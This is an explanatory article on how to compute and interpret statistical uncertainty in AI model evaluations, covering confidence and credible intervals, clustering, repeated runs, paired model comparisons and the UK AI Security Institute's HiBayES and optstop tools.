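# Statistical uncertainty in AI evaluations: the case made by the UK AI Security Institute's Science of Evaluation team

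## What a test score estimates and why its uncertainty matters

An evaluation of an AI model is a test in which the model attempts a set of tasks and a program, a person or another model scores what it produces. Each question or task is an item, and each attempt at an item is a run. Companies and governments use the scores to compare models and to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems. Testers usually report the result as a single percentage. That percentage is an estimate, because other items, or a second run on the same items, would have produced a somewhat different figure. A team of British government researchers argues that testers should calculate this uncertainty, publish it and use it when they make decisions.

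The Science of Evaluation team is part of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the UK government that dates from November 2023. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page, and tests leading models before and after release. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, describes the team's aim as being "an independent voice on the quality and limitations" of capability measurements, including AISI's own. The agenda also says that people in the field disagree about methods and vocabulary, the tools are immature, and the data analysis is "haphazard". The team is led by Cozmin Ududec, a physicist by training who earlier co-led AISI's testing of unreleased models, according to *Coz Ududec*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS.

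The team made its main statistical case in May 2025 in *HiBayES*, a paper by Lennart Luettgau, Harry Coppock, Magda Dubois, Christopher Summerfield and Ududec. The paper presents a method and a free software package for analysing evaluations. The method uses hierarchical Bayesian models, which have parameters at several levels, such as runs within items and items within subjects, and combine the data with assumptions that the analyst has to state beforehand.

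### Why a score varies

Some of the variation comes from the choice of questions. The writers of a 100-question chemistry test could have written a different 100, and a model that is strong on acids and weak on polymers would score higher on some versions than on others.

Randomness in the model's answers adds further uncertainty. A language model normally writes its answer one word or word-piece at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it has computed, so it can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post for the machine learning conference ICLR, lists less obvious causes, including hardware that does not compute exactly the same thing twice and random events in the environment where an AI agent works. Luettgau and colleagues also include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model.

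In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) splits the score on item *i* into two parts, *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ. *x*ᵢ is the average score the model would get on that item over endless runs, and *ε*ᵢ is the chance deviation from that average in one run. The variance of the scores (the average squared distance from their mean) is then the variance of the *x*ᵢ plus the average variance of the *ε*ᵢ.

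The two parts can differ a good deal between tests with similar average scores. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separated them for 22 leading models. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of that work, compares two tasks on which a set of these models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, the other of logical statements to classify as valid or invalid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between runs of the same item than they did on the logic task, but more from one item to the next.

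Graders make errors too. For open-ended answers, many testers now use a second language model as the grader, an "autograder", because human marking is slow and expensive. Earlier studies, summarised in AISI's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025), found that autograders tend to favour answers from models of their own family, longer answers and certain styles of writing. Random marking errors average out as items accumulate, but a bias of this kind remains however long the test is. To tell bias from noise, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues fit a regression in *Skewed Score* (2025), a formula that explains each mark by adding up the effects of who graded the answer, which model wrote it, how long it was and so on. In their running example, a researcher and her autograder mark the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The formula has a term for the grader, coded +1 for the autograder and −1 for the human.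 Its estimate is clearly below zero, which means that the autograder gives lower marks. Another term, for the combination of grader and model, shows whether the autograder favours one model over another. The same regression also compares the models under test, so the tester needs no separate study of the grader. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2026 conference paper with the same framework, adds ways to correct for the biases and to simulate how far graders would agree without them. The examples in both papers use simulated data, so they show that the method can find a bias but not how large the biases of real autograders are.

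### The standard error and the 95% interval

The usual measure of the uncertainty from sampling is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. When every item is either right or wrong and the model attempts each one once, the formula is short:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of items. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 items right. Then *p* is 0.25, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.1875, and the square root of 0.1875/100 is about 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so in this case it runs from roughly 16.5% to 33.5%. The "95%" describes the method: if a tester repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. HiBayES reports a credible interval instead, which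 holds the true value with a stated probability, given the data, the statistical model and the prior (the probabilities that the analyst assigned to the possible values beforehand).

The interval is wide, and it narrows slowly, in proportion to 1/√*n*. With 1,000 items and the same score, the margin is still about ±2.7 points, and a tester needs 4,000 items to halve it again. The formula assumes a fairly large number of independent items. It doesn't account for grader bias, so an autograder that is too generous can produce a narrow interval around the wrong value.

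### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

"The true value" in the last few paragraphs can mean two things. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name both in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on exactly the items in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the potential items of the same kind.

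Two imaginary models show why this matters for the interval. Both score 25 on the same 100 four-option questions. Model A gets the same 25 right and the other 75 wrong every time, while Model B picks its answers at random. If the tester runs the same test again, A scores 25 again, but B might score 19 or 31. A's benchmark accuracy is therefore exactly 25%, with a standard error of zero, while B's single score has a standard error of 4.3 points as an estimate of its benchmark accuracy. If the tester instead uses 100 new questions of the same kind, A's score can also vary, because the new set may contain more or fewer questions that A answers correctly. The standard error is then 4.3 points for both models.

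In Miller's notation, *p*(1 − *p*) includes both the variance of the *x*ᵢ and the variance of the luck. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy includes both parts, while uncertainty about benchmark accuracy includes only the luck, because the items are fixed. The interval for benchmark accuracy is therefore narrower, except in cases like B's, where all items are equally hard for the model. Repeated runs can reduce the uncertainty from luck towards zero, but only more items can reduce the uncertainty from the choice of items.

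Real agents often look more like A than like B. On GAIA, a benchmark of 165 practical tasks for AI agents, Luettgau and colleagues found that models mostly passed all their attempts at a task or failed all of them. NIST found a milder form of the same pattern. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the ordinary formula gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. NIST adds that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the data show that one model is better on those questions, but not that it would be better on similar ones.

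Which of the two a tester wants depends on the test's purpose. Miller wants to estimate generalized accuracy, the skill behind the score, so he assumes that the items are drawn at random from an unseen, infinite "super-population". This seems the right target for questions of danger, where the concern is what a model can do beyond the particular hacking puzzles in a test. But the assumption is a strong one, because test writers do not draw items at random. They write items that they can think of and can mark. If those items are easier than real attacks, or just different from them, no interval computed from the scores will reveal it.

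### What follows for decisions near a threshold

Luettgau and colleagues argue that uncertainty in test scores matters because people use the scores to make decisions about AI models. Some of these decisions depend on whether a score crosses a threshold. The paper's example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to dangerous abilities. The scores are estimates from limited samples, yet most reports give only the point value. When a score is near the threshold, a reader cannot tell whether the model's true score is on that side or the reported score fell there by chance, so a decision based on it has no stated basis.

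The paper gives no count to support its claim about most reports. Miller made much the same observation in 2024, with the Llama 3 technical report as a notable exception. The rest of the paper's reasoning holds for any test with a finite number of items, although, as the paper acknowledges, it matters much less when a model scores 75% against a threshold of 25%.

In the team's example, a model becomes a concern when it scores 25% on some benchmark. If one model scores 24.9% and another 25.1%, the gap is weak grounds for calling the first harmless and the second risky, since it amounts to two answers on a test of 1,000 items. To measure a score near 25% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points either way, a tester would need about 720,000 items.

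The example contains two objections, and statistics can address only the first. The first is that the measurement is too coarse to show which side of 25% a model's true score is on, and an interval shows that uncertainty directly. The second is that a model with a true score of 24.9% is hardly safer than one with 25.1%. That is an objection to sharp thresholds, and it would remain even if both scores were known perfectly.

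Even for the complaint about measurement, an interval gives limited guidance. The model with 25 correct answers out of 100 has an interval from 16.5% to 33.5%, which contains the 25% threshold. A cautious regulator could treat a model as dangerous unless its whole interval lies below the threshold, while a developer keen to release could treat it as safe unless the whole interval lies above. They would reach opposite conclusions about this model from the same correctly computed interval. The table shows how much the two rules differ.

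| The model counts as over the 25% line if | Correct answers needed, of 100 | Correct answers needed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| the upper end of its interval is above 25% | 18 | 225 |
| its score is above 25% | 26 | 251 |
| the lower end of its interval is above 25% | 35 | 278 |

The cautious and permissive rules give opposite verdicts when a model gets between 18 and 34 answers out of 100 correct. Choosing between them requires judging which error is worse: restricting a model whose true score is below the line, or releasing one whose true score is above it. A tester can make that judgement explicit by using *q*, the probability that the true score exceeds 25%. The tester should restrict the model when *q* times the harm of a missed danger is greater than (1 − *q*) times the harm of a false alarm. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should therefore restrict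 the model once *q* passes 10%. If all true scores seemed equally likely before the test, 20 correct answers out of 100 are enough to pass that threshold, while someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would need 25.

Luettgau and colleagues ask for "probabilistic judgment and decision criteria". HiBayES supplies the probabilities, but the harm from each possible error has to be judged separately. They recommend checking whether a model's interval overlaps the threshold, but do not say what to do if it does. In the related case of two models whose intervals partly overlap, they call the result "inconclusive". A scientist can accept that result, but someone who must release or withhold a model on a given date will end up applying one of the rules in the table, knowingly or not.

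Collecting more data narrows the range where the rules give different answers, from 17 points with 100 items to about 5 with 1,000. This is cheap for a multiple-choice test but may not be for an agent that works through long tasks, since the computation for a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Luettgau and colleagues expect that evaluations of such systems will increasingly have to rely on fewer than 20 or 30 data points.

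## Error bars for few items and repeated runs

The ±1.96 standard errors in the last section come from the central limit theorem. If a tester repeated a test many times with fresh, independent items, the average scores would form a bell curve around the true value, even though each item's score is only 0 or 1. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Miller recommends this method for any evaluation with many independent items. This includes tests that give partial credit, where the standard error is calculated from the observed spread of the scores instead of *p*(1 − *p*). However, many tests of advanced abilities have few items, and those items are often related.

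### Few items

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), simulated tests to measure how often an interval contains the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random from 0 to 100%. For each one they generated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, or 80,000 in all. With 100 items, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

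Most of that shortfall comes from tests in which the model gets every item right or every item wrong, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. All totals from 0 to 100 are equally likely in this simulation, so about 2% of the tests end that way, which explains nearly 2 of the missing 2.5 percentage points. With 10 items, the two extreme totals are 2 of only 11 possibilities, and coverage is about 77%. The simple formula is therefore fairly accurate for a score near 50% on 100 independent items, but much less accurate when a model almost always fails, as in many tests for dangerous abilities, or almost always succeeds.

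*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it had web access. The simple formula gives an interval from 94.1% to 101.9% for this result, even though no model can score above 100%.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. The simple formula computes one standard error from the observed score, whereas Wilson's method computes a separate one for each possible true accuracy. The interval contains every value that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. If Astra's true accuracy were 90%, the standard error for 50 items would be 4.2 points. The observed 98% is 1.9 standard errors away, so the interval includes 90%. It excludes 89%, for which the distance is slightly more than 2 standard errors. The full interval runs from 89.5% to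 99.6%.

| Correct answers | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 100 | 16.5% to 33.5% | 17.5% to 34.3% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% |

The last row matters most for safety because a model that fails all 20 hacking tasks may still succeed on 16% of tasks of that kind.

Even the better interval doesn't account for some sources of error. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, until the physicists who supplied the problems found mistakes in their own solutions. Chandra's team also ran each agent only once, to save time and money. They warn readers about the resulting statistical error but don't estimate its size.

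Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one with a uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand. For 49 correct answers out of 50, the Bayesian interval runs from 89.6% to 99.5%, almost the same as Wilson's. Both had good coverage in the simulations, but the simulations favored the Bayesian method because they drew accuracies from exactly the distribution it assumes. The bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the observed scores, did poorly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against it for tests with fewer than 100 items.

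Bowyer and colleagues decline to say how many items make the simple formula safe, since the number depends on the case. They argue that a tester needn't know it, because the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse on large tests. That seems right for a single score on independent items.

### Related items

Items can also be related. Some of the electronic structure problems in TheoPhysEval build on each other. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in that set that spoiled several of its answers, so those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

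Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For every pair of items in the same group, such as two questions about one text, the tester multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. The product is positive when both scores are above average or both are below. The tester adds up these products, divides by the square of the number of items, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error barely changes, but if they always agree, each group counts as a single observation.

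Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that an Anthropic model's score on this test had an ordinary standard error of 0.44 and a clustered one of 1.34. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so a tester cannot guess the size of the correction from the test's format.

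However, the clustered formula needs many groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it still gave the wrong coverage on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage. That model again had the advantage of matching the process that generated the data. With mismatched priors, its coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the ordinary methods.

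### Partial pooling in HiBayES

HiBayES also builds the groups into the statistical model. In their first example, Luettgau and colleagues use the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The analysis has four steps:

1. Each subject has one unknown success rate *p*, and the number of correct answers depends on it as the number of heads depends on the bias of a coin.
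2. The analyst converts each *p* into log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), a scale without end points, and assumes that the subjects' log-odds come from a common bell curve.
3. The centre and width of this bell curve are unknown as well, so the analyst gives each of them a prior.
4. A program draws thousands of combinations of all these values, in proportion to how well each fits the data and the priors together. The narrowest range that holds 95% of the draws for a subject is its credible interval.

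Each subject's estimate then falls between the value its own data would give and the common centre. This is called partial pooling. An estimate based on few items moves further towards the centre than one based on many. Here both subjects have plenty of data, so their estimates hardly move. The estimates are 47% for coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (interval 83% to 85%).

Luettgau and colleagues draw two conclusions from this example that don't hold up well. One is that conventional error bars are much narrower than theirs and so encourage overconfidence. But their chart compares conventional bars of one standard error with HiBayES 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide by definition. Ordinary 95% intervals for the same data run from 44.2% to 49.8% and from 83.1% to 84.9%, nearly matching the HiBayES intervals.

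The other is that the plain average overstates Claude's overall performance. The plain average is about 78%, because it counts every item equally and most of the items test reasoning. HiBayES counts the subjects equally, which puts the overall score midway between them, at about 65.5%. The plain average describes performance on this particular mix of items, and the midpoint describes performance when coding and reasoning matter equally. A tester can also get the midpoint by averaging the two subject scores.

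Partial pooling has more effect when data are scarce, which is when HiBayES is meant to be used, and the prior can then dominate the estimates. In this example, the prior for the width of the bell curve has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy. This is a strong expectation that a model is about equally good at both subjects. The actual gap was about 1.8 in log-odds, and thousands of items were enough to outweigh the prior. If a model instead got 9 of 20 coding items and 17 of 20 reasoning items right, the same analysis would, by an approximate calculation, estimate its accuracy at roughly 63% and 65%, so a gap of 40 points would almost disappear.

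Keller and colleagues at NIST used a related approach in their study of 22 AI models. Their statistical model estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It gave much the same scores as simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, and the data can check only some of them. Width alone doesn't show whether an interval is good, although Luettgau and colleagues present wider intervals as an advantage and the NIST team does the same for narrower ones. An interval should be as narrow as possible while still covering the true value at the stated rate.

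### The dispute over priors

Critics of Bayesian methods often object that the analyst chooses the prior, and so partly chooses the result. Luettgau and colleagues reply that the analyst has to state the choice openly, so others can criticise it. They prefer "mildly informative" priors to uniform ones, which they consider often unreasonable because a tester usually knows whether a test is easy or hard. They also advise simulating data from the priors alone to see whether the results look sensible, which would probably have exposed the narrow prior in their own example.

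Bowyer and colleagues also favour Bayesian methods, but they take the opposite view of priors. They use uniform priors throughout, so that the benchmark results alone determine the error bars, and they warn that an unjustified prior can introduce bias. This works well for a single score, as the near-match with Wilson's interval shows. It helps less in a hierarchical model, where the tester still has to specify how much the groups are likely to differ. Two or three groups are too few to estimate that variation well, so the tester should publish the results under several priors.

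Computation is a smaller objection. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the statistics need almost no computing power compared with running the AI models. The fitting can still fail, however. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), an AISI paper, reports one analysis of scores from 0 to 10 in which the fitting software flagged 7,982 of 8,000 draws as unreliable. Arawjo notes that hierarchical models are hard to fit to small samples, and found that a Bayesian method for comparing two models on shared pass/fail items gets worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, whereas Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for fewer than 20. A tester who needs only one score can avoid the dispute by using the Wilson interval.

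### What repeated runs can and cannot do

When new items are expensive, testers often run the old ones again. In Miller's notation from the last section, *x*ᵢ is the model's long-run average on item *i* and *ε*ᵢ is the luck of a single run. If a tester runs each of *n* items *K* times and averages the results, the variance of the overall score is

( Var(*x*) + average Var(*ε*ᵢ) / *K* ) / *n*

Miller works through a case in which the items' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(*x*) is then 1/12 and the average variance from luck is 1/6, so running each item once gives a total variance of 1/4 (before dividing by *n*). Running each item four times cuts the variance from luck to 1/24 and the total to 1/8.

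| Runs per item | Variance left | Width of interval left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| no limit | 33% | 58% |

Running each item four times halves the variance, and no number of repeated runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Running four times as many items once each would cut it by three-quarters with the same total number of runs.

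Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, to remove luck with fewer runs. At temperature zero, a model always gives its more likely answer to a true/false question, so it is certain to either pass or fail each item. If its success rates were evenly spread before, the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated runs cannot reduce it.

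A worse mistake is to count runs as if they were items. Model A from the last section always gets the same 25 of 100 questions right, so ten runs produce 250 correct answers out of 1,000. The simple formula gives a standard error of 1.4 points, but the correct figure for new questions is still 4.3. Averaging the runs for each item first, and computing the standard error from those averages, corrects the mistake.

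In real data, repetition can help even less than in Miller's example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Unlimited repetition could have narrowed the intervals by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. Intervals that treated every run as an independent item were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature, and Zhou and colleagues expect repetition to help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

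They still advise two or three runs per item in a pilot, because a tester who runs each item only once can't tell luck from differences between items. Beyond that, whether to add runs or items depends on cost. In their data, repeating items became the better choice once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an extra run. Writing a realistic hacking task and checking that it works probably costs far more than that, unless each run is very expensive too.

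### Stopping early with optstop

A tester who fixes the number of runs in advance may keep paying for runs long after the result is clear. In August 2026 AISI released optstop, a free program by Toby Pilditch that checks results as they arrive and stops sampling early. It applies two rules, both to single items and to whole groups, such as one model on one benchmark. The precision rule stops sampling when the credible interval (97% by default) is narrower than a width the tester has chosen, for example 5 percentage points. For cases where reaching that width would take too long, the stabilisation rule fits a line through the most recent interval widths and stops sampling when the line is nearly flat.

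Pilditch tested the program on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and 10 planned runs per item. The program completed all the runs but recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed no score by more than 2.2 percentage points.

The plan was generous, though. In five of the nine cases, the program was still sampling after one full pass through the items, so a tester who had planned one run per item would have saved nothing. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a blog post about the program, acknowledges that leaner designs may save less. Fixed samples of the same size as the stopped ones also did well. When Pilditch took them in random order, their pass/fail scores were on average within 1.7 points of the full result. The program's advantage is that the tester doesn't have to guess the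 right sample size beforehand.

Early stopping is most dangerous when success is rare, because a string of failures can make an estimate look more certain than it is. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine cases had a rate that low, so Pilditch tested the safeguard on artificial data with a true rate of 0.65%. Sampling stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7% without the safeguard, but went on for 910 runs with it and gave an estimate of 0.8%. However, this experiment applied the safeguard to estimates below 10%, rather than the default of 1%. Since 2.7% is above the default, a tester using the standard settings might still have stopped too soon. Raising the threshold would reduce this risk when testing for rare but dangerous successes.

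In another simulation, with 20 to 100 pass/fail items and 10 runs of each, optstop's 94% intervals contained the true accuracy only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this mainly to small samples, but the variance formula suggests a more specific reason. The intervals describe benchmark accuracy, while the simulation compared them with generalized accuracy. With these settings, the choice of items and the random variation between runs contribute equally to the variance. An interval that included only the variation between runs would contain the true value about 82% of the time, close to what Pilditch found. A tester can use optstop to decide when to stop repeating items, but estimating how the model would do on new items requires a separate interval, computed from the per-item averages.

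## Deciding whether one model is better than another

People mostly use test scores to compare models. If a new model scores 78% and its predecessor 75%, the tester has to decide whether the gap is more than chance. The standard errors of the two scores aren't enough to settle this when both models attempted the same items. A set of items that happens to be easy raises both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes part of the uncertainty.

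### Paired comparison

When two models attempt separate sets of items, the variances of their scores add up, so the standard error of the gap is √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²). When they share items, Miller recommends a paired comparison: subtract one model's score from the other's on each item, then compute the standard error from the list of differences. The variance of the gap is then

( Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*) ) / *n*

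where *A* and *B* are the two models' scores on an item. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items. If their scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the gap without a single extra run.

Miller's example compares two fictional models on MGSM, a test with 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. "Galleon" scores 75.3% and "Dreadnought" 78.0%, with a correlation of 0.37 between their scores. The ordinary standard error of each score is 0.9 points. But a model that can solve a problem in one language can often solve it in another, so the 2,500 items are not independent. The clustered standard errors, which account for this, are 1.6 and 1.5 points.

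| How the tester treats the items | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the 2.7-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, unpaired | 1.3 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Independent, paired | 1.0 | 0.7 to 4.7 |
| Clustered, unpaired | 2.2 | −1.6 to 7.0 |
| Clustered, paired | 1.7 | −0.7 to 6.1 |

A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero. Dreadnought's lead isn't significant once the tester accounts for the translations, though it looks significant in the first two rows. Pairing without clustering makes the lead look more convincing than it is, so a tester needs both corrections.

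Pairing requires both models' results on every item. A reader who has only the two averages must use the wider unpaired interval.

When two models take the same pass/fail test, the gap between their scores comes only from items that one passes and the other fails. If they agree on all 20 items of a test, the ordinary paired interval shrinks to a point at zero, as if the tester had proved them equal. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that such intervals contain the true difference too rarely on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that includes the correlation between the two AI models. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which had better worst-case coverage in his simulations and is much faster to compute. It adds two imaginary items to the data, one that only the first model passes and one that only the second passes. In the 20-item example, it runs from −12.6 to +12.6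 percentage points.

### How many items a comparison needs

A tester can estimate beforehand whether a test is large enough to reveal a gap of a given size. If each model attempts every item *K* times, Miller's formula for the number of independent items is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × ( *ω*² + (*σ*²(A) + *σ*²(B)) / *K* ) / *δ*²

*δ* is the gap the tester wants to detect. *ω*² is the variance across items of the difference between the models' long-run averages, and the *σ*² terms are the variances from luck in a single run. The two *z* values, which set the error rates, are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *δ*.

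If luck plays no part and *ω*² = 1/9, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 items. Miller says that *ω*² = 1/9 follows from a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives 1/12 for that correlation, which reduces the requirement to about 727 items. The value 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one-third, which is no less plausible. Luck affects the requirement much more than this discrepancy does. If the tester runs each item once and each model's variance from luck is 1/6, as in Miller's other examples, the requirement rises from 969 to about 3,900 items.

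Many tests of advanced abilities are far smaller. For 198 items, the size of GPQA-Diamond, Miller calculates that the smallest gap detectable with 80% power falls from about 13 points with one run per item to about 7.5 with ten. With unlimited runs, it would still be 6.6. With one run per item, a true gap of 3 points would be statistically significant only about 10% of the time. These figures assume that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they probably overstate how much extra runs help on real tests.

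The formula also assumes that the items are independent, so a tester has to plan the number of sources as well as the number of items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a maths test that generates many variants of each problem from a template. Across draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small open model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, 3.9 with 50 templates, 6.6 with 20, and 9.2 with 10. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, and with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

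A rule from survey sampling explains most of this. If *V* problems come from each source, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of the variance that lies between sources. Qiu estimated *ρ* at 0.74 for the templates, so the predicted factor for ten variants of each is 2.8. The measured factor was 3.5, because a draw of 100 templates includes a large share of those available and so varies unusually little. After Qiu corrected for this, the prediction was almost exact. Because *ρ* is so high, going from five variants per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

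On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, which project a task comes from accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variance. But 40 tasks drawn from just two projects give only about as much information as 26 random tasks. Qiu could predict this loss for a typical new system from the public results of ten earlier ones, and three were nearly enough. Evaluators can therefore plan for the loss without running new evaluations.

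Qiu warns that with only ten templates, gaps of 10 points or more between two models can be noise. This is clearly true if each model gets its own draw of templates. If both models attempt the same problems, comparing their scores problem by problem removes the part of the template effect that they share, but Qiu's experiments don't measure how much remains.

### Many comparisons at once

Luettgau and colleagues argue that testers should use one hierarchical model instead of comparing AI models separately on each benchmark. Their example compares two 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on four benchmarks. MBPP and DS-1000 test programming, while BoolQ and RACE-H test reading comprehension, which the paper counts as reasoning. For each benchmark, the researchers first ran a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance. GPT-4o was significantly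 better on DS-1000 and BoolQ. HiBayES, their hierarchical approach, gave the same result. On DS-1000, the credible intervals were 47% to 53% for GPT-4o and 34% to 40% for Claude, and on BoolQ they were 80% to 83% and 75% to 78%.

A conventional interval for the difference shows the size of each gap, as HiBayES does. They count this as an advantage of HiBayES over a t-test, which shows only that a gap exists. Calculated from the midpoints of their intervals, the conventional interval is roughly 9 to 17 points for DS-1000 and 3 to 7 for BoolQ. Both of their analyses use only the total number of correct answers on each benchmark, so they lose the precision that would come from pairing the models' results on shared items.

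The argument for a joint model is stronger when there are many comparisons. With four AI models and four benchmarks, a tester can make 24 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally good and the comparisons were independent, at least one difference would look significant 71% of the time. Testers usually correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison. Luettgau and colleagues write that HiBayES needs no such correction because it estimates all the values together.

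Partial pooling, rather than simultaneous estimation itself, protects against finding false differences between models. The protection is stronger when the statistical model expects the true scores to differ less. Suppose that every score has a standard error *s*, and that the true scores come from a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*. Pooling shrinks the gap between two scores more than it shrinks the gap's standard error, so the ratio of the gap to its standard error is multiplied by √(*τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)). If *τ* equals *s*, two equally good models appear to differ in 0.6% of comparisons instead of 5%. If *τ* is three times *s*, the rate is 3.9%, and it approaches 5% as *τ* grows.

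When the assumed bell curve is right, 95% of the intervals contain the true difference, even among comparisons that the tester picks because they look striking. This is an advantage over t-tests. But HiBayES has to estimate *τ*, and with only two AI models its estimate depends largely on the prior. A prior as narrow as the one in the last section's example prevents false alarms by hiding real differences. Luettgau and colleagues report no simulation of how often their method raises false alarms.

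Arawjo keeps the separate comparisons and corrects for their number. Testing 8 models with 5 prompts each gives 40 combinations and 780 pairs. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk among all 780, so each gap has to exceed about 4.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. This is too strict when the comparisons share items, because their errors are then correlated. For tests with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to account for this correlation.

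### Overlapping and nested intervals

HiBayES compares two AI models using their separate 95% intervals. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the models differ if the intervals don't overlap, and that they are equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. If the intervals overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive.

Treating two scores as different only when their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap is safe, but it misses some differences that a direct test would detect. Suppose that both scores have the same standard error and the errors are independent. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its score, so the scores must be more than 3.92 standard errors apart before the intervals separate. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 times that of one score, so a direct test requires the scores to be only 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, standard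 errors apart.

| Condition for declaring a difference | Gap needed, in standard errors of one score | Gap needed with 1,000 items and scores near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The two intervals do not overlap | 3.92 | 6.2 points |
| The interval for the gap excludes zero, unpaired | 2.77 | 4.4 points |
| The interval for the gap excludes zero, paired, correlation 0.5 | 1.96 | 3.1 points |

When the unpaired test would detect a true gap 80% of the time, the overlap rule would detect it only about half the time. This problem is well known in other fields. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a 2013 paper on health surveys, points out that two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. In simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a paper on comparing statistical samples, 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, and 84% intervals came closest to matching an ordinary 5% significance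 test.

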